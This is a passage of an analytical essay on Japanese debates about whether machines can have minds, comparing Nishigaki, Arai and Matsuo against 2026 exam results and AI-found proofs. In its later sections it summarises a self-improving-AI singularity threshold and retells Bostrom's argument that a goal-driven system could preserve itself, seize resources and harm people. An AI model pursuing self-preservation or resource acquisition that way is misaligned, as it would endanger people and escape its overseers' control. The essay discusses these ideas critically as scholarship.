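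A year later, AI models outscored the top human entrants to the University of Tokyo. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 on the science exam, 50 marks above the best human entrant to Science III, and 452 on the humanities exam, against the best human score of 434. It also beat the top entrants in law and medicine at Kyoto University. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) added that ChatGPT scored 120 out of 120 in science mathematics, up from 38 the year before. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reported that a Google model also passed the top human mark.

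Essays in subjects such as world history remained a weak point, earning about 25% of the marks. Human candidates also do badly on such essays, as the robot's 2016 mock exam showed, so the low score is weaker support for Arai's view than it seems.

These results refute Arai's forecast. She had told Benesse that machines could not get into the most selective national universities, because an AI that gives statistical answers without understanding is helpless with unfamiliar problems. She and Matsuzaki had also seen little hope that machine learning would help with tasks like proving a mathematical formula. The forecast combined the claim that machines do not understand meaning with the claim that they cannot cope with new questions unless they do. Nobody can tell from an exam score whether the machine understood, so Arai could keep the first claim and give up the second. But the project's purpose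 was to find out where people still have an advantage. If machines don't need understanding to do what people do with it, teaching children to read for meaning may be good for them, but it will not protect their jobs in the way she hoped.

Satoshi Kurihara, head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that high scores were natural for a machine that absorbs vast amounts of data, just as calculators beat people at arithmetic, and that people remain better at creating new value. Few people in 2016 would have likened the University of Tokyo's written exam papers to arithmetic, so his response changed where the line is drawn between what machines and people do better.

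### Matsuo and learned features

Matsuo's 2015 book, whose title asks whether artificial intelligence will surpass human beings, was also meant to calm people down. Its reviewer in the magazine 産業能率 (2016) explained that he wanted to correct one-sided ideas and excessive expectations about AI. But Matsuo was much more hopeful than Arai about what had changed.

The change concerns "features", the aspects of the data that a program uses. A shop's program, for example, might use a customer's past purchases to predict what she will buy next. In older machine learning, an engineer usually had to decide which features were relevant, and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. If the engineer chose badly, more data would not fix the problem. In a deep network, each layer turns the output of the layer below into a new description of the data. Training adjusts all the layers together,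 so the network learns its own features.

In *Deep Learning and Advancement of AI*, a 2015 conference paper, Matsuo wrote that the core contribution of deep learning was a feasible way to obtain representations without human intervention. He thought its potential was huge because acquiring representations had long been a key problem for AI. He also admitted that the technology was immature and that researchers had not thought enough about what a representation is.

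Nishigaki would challenge Matsuo on that gap. In his yellowtail argument, he claims that a system with no stake in the matter cannot have a concept, whatever features it finds. Matsuo requires only that a feature let the machine predict and act well.

Matsuo and Arai have similar views of how deep learning works. Arai says it is only statistics, and Matsuo also teaches it as statistics. For a 2020 seminar based on his book *相対化する知性* ("Intelligence made relative"), he introduced it with ordinary curve-fitting, which finds the values that minimise the squared errors. The two disagree about what a very large amount of fitting can produce, and the exam results support Matsuo on performance.

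Readers also associate Matsuo with the idea that intelligence is separate from life, so a machine could become intelligent without the drives of a living thing. It is unconfirmed whether his 2015 book draws this distinction. The distinction would fit his account of features, which assumes nothing about survival or reproduction. It would also put him closer to Nishigaki than he first appears, because both would deny that computers have such drives and would disagree only about whether intelligence needs them. Matsuo's 2025 slides describe the work that machines will do but do not discuss drives or whether intelligence needs them.

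### Matsuo in government

Matsuo has had far more direct access to policy than Nishigaki's followers. By about 2017, according to his slides for the labour ministry, he had served on advisory bodies for several ministries, covering industry, finance, work and communications. He had also chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence since 2014, and was still chair when the society published its 2017 guidelines, which called for AI itself to behave ethically. He became chair of the government's AI Strategy Council in 2023 and of its study group on AI regulation in 2024, and still listed both posts in April 2025.

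By then Matsuo was predicting two waves of automation. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, would take over much desk work. Robots trained on large amounts of data would do physical work, including irregular factory jobs and patient care. He presented this as good news for Japan, an ageing country with less reason than others to fear unemployment. He also saw much room for growth, because 52% of Japanese firms had not begun to digitise, compared with 21% in the United States. He recommended that regional companies order AI systems from local start-ups.

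Matsuo has an interest in this outcome. His laboratory has produced 35 start-ups, runs joint projects with large companies and taught about 27,000 people in the 2024 financial year. He has been an outside director of the technology investor SoftBank Group since 2019. None of this makes his forecasts wrong, but he advises the government on an industry he is helping to build.

### Three answers to the same questions

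Nishigaki, Arai and Matsuo made their cases to different audiences, but their answers to four questions can be compared.

| Question | Nishigaki | Arai | Matsuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the barrier? | A machine's rules come from outside it | A machine calculates without understanding meaning | Engineers had to choose the features by hand |
| Could engineering remove it? | No | Not with present or near-future methods | Yes, and deep learning has begun to |
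| What would count against the view? | No exam score would | Success on unfamiliar questions | Learned features that fail outside narrow tasks |
| What should the public fear? | People who hide behind a machine's verdict | Workers who read no better than a machine | Little, in his 2025 slides, which stress what Japan can gain |

Arai and Nishigaki both say that machines handle symbols without grasping what they mean, but for different reasons. Nishigaki thinks meaning exists only for a living thing, so a better algorithm would change nothing. Arai points to a limit of mathematical methods, and she tied her claim to tasks that anyone could set and mark. The chatbots' success therefore damages her position much more than his. She risked being proved wrong in a way that Nishigaki did not, and she produced useful evidence about which questions were hard for machines and why.

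Matsuo also risked being wrong, though he named no test as public as Arai's. The prediction in his row follows from his argument. If networks find useful features for themselves, they should be able to do varied work in offices, factories and homes. The exam results support him only in part, because exam questions are clearly stated, and much of the work he expects machines to do doesn't come as clearly stated questions.

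The three also disagree about jobs. Arai and Matsuzaki cited an estimate that computers threatened about 47% of American jobs. In a talk that VoiceTube reposted, Arai asked how many of the people who lost their jobs would find new ones once AI could learn better than most of them. Matsuo expects machines to do even more of people's work than Arai did, and hopes this will happen quickly. Nishigaki is concerned first with who answers for a machine's mistakes. That question becomes more pressing if Matsuo is right, because more decisions will then depend on machines that Nishigaki thinks cannot be responsible for anything.

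## Can the argument be tested? Objections and replies

If no exam score could count against Nishigaki's view, his argument is open to the charge that no possible observation could, which would make it unfalsifiable. No known Japanese critic explicitly calls the argument unfalsifiable, circular or true by definition, though a fuller search of reviews and blogs might find one. Katsuya Yamamoto, who went through *AI Genron* chapter by chapter, does not raise the point.

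### The charge

The first difficulty in testing the argument is closure, which, as Yamamoto notes, Nishigaki ties closely to unknowability from outside. Suppose an engineer claims that a machine has become closed in this sense, and an observer tries to predict its behaviour. If the predictions fail, the machine may be closed, or it may be an ordinary program too complicated to follow, which Nishigaki would call pseudo-autonomous. Even if they succeed for a year, the machine's rules might later change in a way nobody foresaw. So no outside test can show that a machine has closure or conclusively show that it lacks it.

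Nishigaki decides whether a machine is heteronomous by asking where its rules came from. Since people wrote its program, he concludes that it is. By this test every program is heteronomous whatever it does, so no performance can count against his thesis. The reasoning also risks being circular, because computers are said to lack minds because they are heteronomous, and to be heteronomous because they are computers.

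Organisms raise the same difficulty, since an observer cannot establish closure in a cat either, but evidence can help slightly more with them. Some nematode worms have only a few hundred nerve cells. If biologists built a model that predicted everything such a worm did, including how it would learn, they would have a strong case that the worm is not closed. Nishigaki could always reply that some deeper change in the worm's rules was still to come.

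A defender might do better to drop the appeal to the unknowable and rely on a difference anyone can observe. An engineer can copy a program, run the copy with the same inputs and the same random numbers, and get the same output, which nobody can do with a cat. But this difference separates digital computers from nearly everything else, including storms, so it does not distinguish living things from non-living ones.

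A more promising repair is to return to Maturana and Varela's criterion of whether a system makes its own components. A biologist can watch a cell build its membrane, and no computer manufactures its own chips. This criterion would suit Hideo Kawamoto's observer-free reading of autopoiesis, which Hashimoto contrasted with Nishigaki's. The repaired claim is testable and, for present computers, plainly true, but it establishes much less. It does not explain why a thing that does not build its own parts cannot think, and engineers might one day make a machine that builds its own.

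### A claim about what a mind is

The best reply to the charge is that most of Nishigaki's argument is a claim about what a mind is, not a prediction, and people do not test such claims by measuring performance. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because whether a note is genuine depends on who issued it. Nishigaki thinks of autonomy in a similar way, so pointing out how well a machine imitates a thinking person does not answer his argument.

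The reply fits the way Nishigaki presented his theory. He argued that nobody could build a truly desirable information society while the concept of information was shaky. Scholars in related fields still do conceptual work of this kind. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual analysis in an AI journal, traces the idea of closure from a logical paradox to the mind in living things.

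Although Nishigaki's claim is conceptual, he still needs a reason to prefer his definition of a mind, since other philosophers define a mind by what it can do or by whether it has any experience. His reason is that meaning exists only for a creature with something at stake. This is plausible for a concept such as *hamachi*, but it is harder to see what a creature has at stake in the concept of a prime number, and much of what people call intelligence deals with such concepts.

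According to Yamamoto's summary, Nishigaki treats even the scientific account of the universe before life began as a hypothesis, a "story about the world" that most scientists believe for now and correct when they find mistakes. By that standard, neocybernetics is also a story open to correction. This makes it more important to ask what sort of discovery would lead Nishigaki to correct it, but neither Yamamoto nor any other reviewer discussed so far has asked him.

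The conceptual reply has an advantage over other arguments that AI must fail, because it does not depend on the limits of mathematics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human "neurocognitive system". Rapaport (2023) replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they had shown only that it is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. The same objection applies to Arai's argument from the limits of mathematics, but not to Nishigaki's, since better mathematics would not change where a machine's rules come from.

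This protection covers only his claims about autonomy, responsibility and mind. He also predicts that computers will not surpass human intelligence and that the singularity will not come, and a definition cannot guarantee that these predictions are right.

### What the proofs of 2026 count against

Three of Nishigaki's claims can be tested against evidence. He holds that a machine depends on processing past data, that it cannot produce anything really new, and that it will therefore not surpass human beings. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved two well-known conjectures, and these proofs bear on all three claims.

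The first was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October and that the company released it with a second version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

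The second was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

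The claim about past data is partly right, since language models learn from existing text, but it is wrong as a limit on what they can produce. Nobody had a proof of either conjecture, so there was none to copy. A smaller example comes from Japan. The year before *AI Genron* came out, the information-society scholar Shumpei Kumon wrote in his report *人類文明と人工知能Ⅰ* ("Human civilisation and artificial intelligence I") that shogi professionals were giving up the *yagura* opening, long the most respected in the game, because a program had found an attack against it that they could not beat.

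Nishigaki could answer the objection about novelty with a distinction he took from Meillassoux, between picking an outcome from a complete list and producing something that was on no list. A proof written in Lean is a finite string of symbols that obeys fixed rules. A computer with unlimited time could write out every such string in order, including the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so in this sense the AI only found an item on a list.

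The reply is consistent, but it applies to people as well as machines. Every proof a human mathematician has put into such a language is on the same list, and by similar reasoning so is every novel of finite length. If finding an item on that list is not real creation, then mathematicians do not create anything when they prove theorems either, and the distinction gives living things no advantage over machines. One could still argue that organisms can change what is possible at all, as the origin of life did. Perhaps they can, but a machine would not need that power to overtake people in mathematics.

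A defender could point out that people contributed by posing both conjectures, deciding that they mattered, and giving the machines the task. The defender might add that real novelty lies in asking a new question or inventing a new field, and that machines will not do this. That claim would be testable, and anyone who made it would be taking the risk that Arai took with exam questions. The defender could also describe the systems as intelligence amplifiers, which is what Nishigaki wanted computers to be. That description fits the stage at which experts studied the finished proof and learned from it, but it fits the search less well, because there the system did the thinking that a mathematician would otherwise have had to do.

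Whether machines surpass human intellect depends on the standard used. They now solve some problems that the best specialists had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that machines cannot surpass us. But two proofs do not show that machines surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. Nishigaki sometimes uses a different standard. According to Yamamoto, he denies that networked AI is guaranteed to reach universal, absolute knowledge. No proof will refute that, but very few people who worry about the singularity are worried about absolute knowledge. Kodansha published *AI Jinruigaku* in May 2026, five months before the first of the two proofs, so the book cannot contain his answer to them.

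### The singularity as a threshold

Ishizaki and Sugiyama, researchers at Arai's institute, NII, do not address Nishigaki's question at all in their research poster *Will Modern AI Reach Singularity?* They define the singularity as the moment when language models amplify their own intelligence autonomously and exponentially, and then ask what would have to be true for that to happen.

Ishizaki and Sugiyama take the main condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an intelligence explosion needs an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that can be improved repeatedly so that each system builds a better one. They look for such a method in existing techniques. Some language models grade their own answers and learn from the grades. Others rewrite the program they use to improve code, or test and correct code they have written. Combined, these techniques might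 form a loop of self-improvement.

Whether the loop takes off depends on two quantities. The first, *c*max, is the highest complexity of code the model can write, which they say is roughly determined by its parameters, its starting data and the format of the prompt it uses to reward itself. The second, γ, is the complexity of the code it needs to program itself completely. If *c*max is greater than γ, the model is an extendible method and Chalmers's condition is met.

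Ishizaki and Sugiyama also consider how a population of such models would grow. Ordinary malicious software spreads according to the logistic model, d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of copies, *r* is the rate at which they multiply and *K* is the most that the environment can hold. Growth is fast at first and stops as *N* approaches *K*. Ishizaki and Sugiyama add a term, ε(*N*), for the models' ability to improve themselves, and conclude that if d*N*/d*t* always stays positive, growth will be faster than exponential. This does not follow, because logistic growth is also positive until it reaches the limit. Faster-than-exponential growth would require the extra term to grow quickly enough to keep raising the limit, and whether it would do so is in dispute.

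The approach is speculative, and nobody can apply the condition without measuring both quantities, but it does identify what to measure. The condition also does not involve life, meaning or the origin of a system's rules. A model could pass the threshold while remaining heteronomous in Nishigaki's sense, because people would have written the first version of the loop. The event Nishigaki calls a myth could therefore happen even if his account of mind is entirely correct.

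### Danger without a mind

A more practical objection is that machines without minds can still do harm, as Kawashima's example of the 2010 stock market crash shows.

Kumon's report is useful on this point, although it does not reply to Nishigaki or list him in its bibliography, which does include Arai and Matsuo. Kumon shares Nishigaki's doubt that present digital computers could have minds. He follows the AI writer George Zarkadakis, who argued that a machine running on formal logic gets stuck on self-referential statements such as "I am a liar", which people handle easily. Unlike Nishigaki, Kumon does not think the barrier is permanent. Zarkadakis pointed out that brain cells are not conscious either, and saw no reason why a mind could not arise from other materials. Nishigaki would reject that step as naive realism. Kumon accepts it, though he does not expect such a machine within 20 or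 30 years, and he concludes that governments should agree to ban the development of general AI before anybody succeeds.

Kumon defines general AI as understanding language, having consciousness and pursuing goals it has set itself. Yet two of the arguments he retells do not require a machine with consciousness or understanding. Yuval Noah Harari imagines mindless algorithms that serve people's needs better than people can, so that authority gradually passes to the algorithms and human beings lose their usefulness. Nick Bostrom points out that a system with almost any final goal, even calculating the digits of pi, could better achieve it by preserving itself and gathering resources, and could end up using human beings as raw material.

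Nishigaki could answer that whoever gave the system its goal is responsible for the result. He would be right about responsibility, and he has never said that machines without minds are harmless. But blaming the right person prevents harm only if that person can foresee it and step in, or at least has consequences to fear afterwards. Until somebody stops it, a machine pursuing a goal it was given can do as much harm as one pursuing a goal of its own, so precautions against a very capable machine have to be designed around what it can do.

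### The origin of a belief

Tracing the singularity hypothesis to monotheism does not refute it. Nishigaki's defenders can partly answer this objection by arguing that if people believe a forecast only because its proponents are confident, learning that this confidence came from a religious story is a good reason to trust the proponents less. This answer was stronger in 2018, when much of the case for the singularity consisted of extrapolated curves. It weakens as forecasters acquire evidence that people can check whatever their religion, such as a proof in Lean.

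The historical part of the thesis also has problems. The religious tone can be recognised without Nishigaki's theory, since critics with no interest in autopoiesis had noticed it too. Kumon quotes the American writer Martin Ford, who called the singularity a quasi-religion for the technical elite. Kumon also describes the Japanese engineer Motoaki Saito, whose hopes went well beyond Kurzweil's. Saito imagined networks of nerve-like connections developing in six stages, from simple organisms through the human brain to the planet, the galaxy, the universe and something larger still. He remarked that there was no need to panic about a mere singularity when there was so much further to go. Nishigaki could say that Saito had picked up a Western story, and perhaps Saito had, but his enthusiasm also fits Kawashima's observation that the wish for artificial life exists in Japan too.

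Harari does not fit Nishigaki's picture very well either. Nishigaki listed him among the transhumanists, but on Kumon's reading, Harari described the worship of data as a new religion and wanted scientists to examine its dogma critically. Nishigaki was asking for something quite similar.

### Robots that develop their own meanings

The objection closest to Nishigaki's own thinking is that a robot might develop meanings for itself. Tadahiro Taniguchi, a robotics researcher at Ritsumeikan University, works on "symbol emergence" and draws on many of the same sources as Nishigaki. In the 2015 conference paper *Symbol System as an Emergent System*, he criticised AI researchers for assuming that symbols are detached from any particular sense or body. He argued that a system of symbols is part of a larger system from which it emerges, and that researchers should study it from the viewpoint of whoever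 is using the symbols. He and his colleagues use robots with bodies and senses to investigate how such a system could emerge.

If a robot forms its own categories by seeing, touching and moving things, and then agrees with others on signs for them, its meanings do not come only from a programmer. A robot that had worked for years in a fish market would therefore challenge Nishigaki's argument more than a network trained only on pictures of yellowtail.

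Nishigaki still has two replies. The first is that the robot remains heteronomous, because people wrote the procedure by which it learns. The second is that it has nothing at stake, because it does not eat the fish or go hungry without them. The first reply brings back the problem of testability. The second is better, because it suggests what would make a difference. A robot that had to find its own energy and repair its own body, and that would cease to exist if it classified things badly, would have something like a stake. Nishigaki would then have to say whether that was enough or whether the robot would have to be biologically alive.

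Not all theorists of autopoiesis draw the line as firmly as Nishigaki. Kawamoto, who disagrees with him about the role of the observer, wrote in an essay on "super-learning" machines that information does not operate as a system on its own, but neither does the mind. He thought information resembled consciousness in that it extends itself without limit by taking in matters from other domains, and added that information connected to computers creates new realities as it continues to operate. He did not claim that computers are alive, but his comparison crosses the boundary that Nishigaki wants to keep.

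Taniguchi and Nishigaki did meet, on friendly terms. In an afterword to a 2023 collection on the boundaries of meaning, Taniguchi recalled finding *Kiso Jōhōgaku*, Nishigaki's book on fundamental informatics, in the Kyoto University co-op as a doctoral student. He was astonished at how much its framework shared with his own, though it had no method for using robots to bring in the physical world. He wrote his 2006 thesis partly with Nishigaki in mind as a reader and later presented it at Nishigaki's seminar in Tokyo. About a year afterwards, Nishigaki suggested that he write a book. Taniguchi's first book, which followed, was about whether people can build robots that communicate, and it helped to start the Japanese research community in this field.

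Nishigaki argued that machines can never have minds, yet he encouraged Taniguchi's work, one of the most interesting attempts to study meaning by building machines. These positions need not conflict, because a robot can model how meaning arises without having any meanings of its own, just as a computer can model a storm without producing rain. Taniguchi had wanted to understand what meaning is for human beings, and he regretted that people had come to see his work as a theory for AI and robots.

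Taniguchi also regretted that the two theories had produced so little together. He says that a chapter in the 2023 book was the first attempt to work out their similarities and differences. Its contributors argued for more than a year, often about how to interpret basic terms such as "system" and "embodiment". They still held somewhat different views on whether robots could ever share meaning with people, and Taniguchi was content to publish the book with that disagreement left in.
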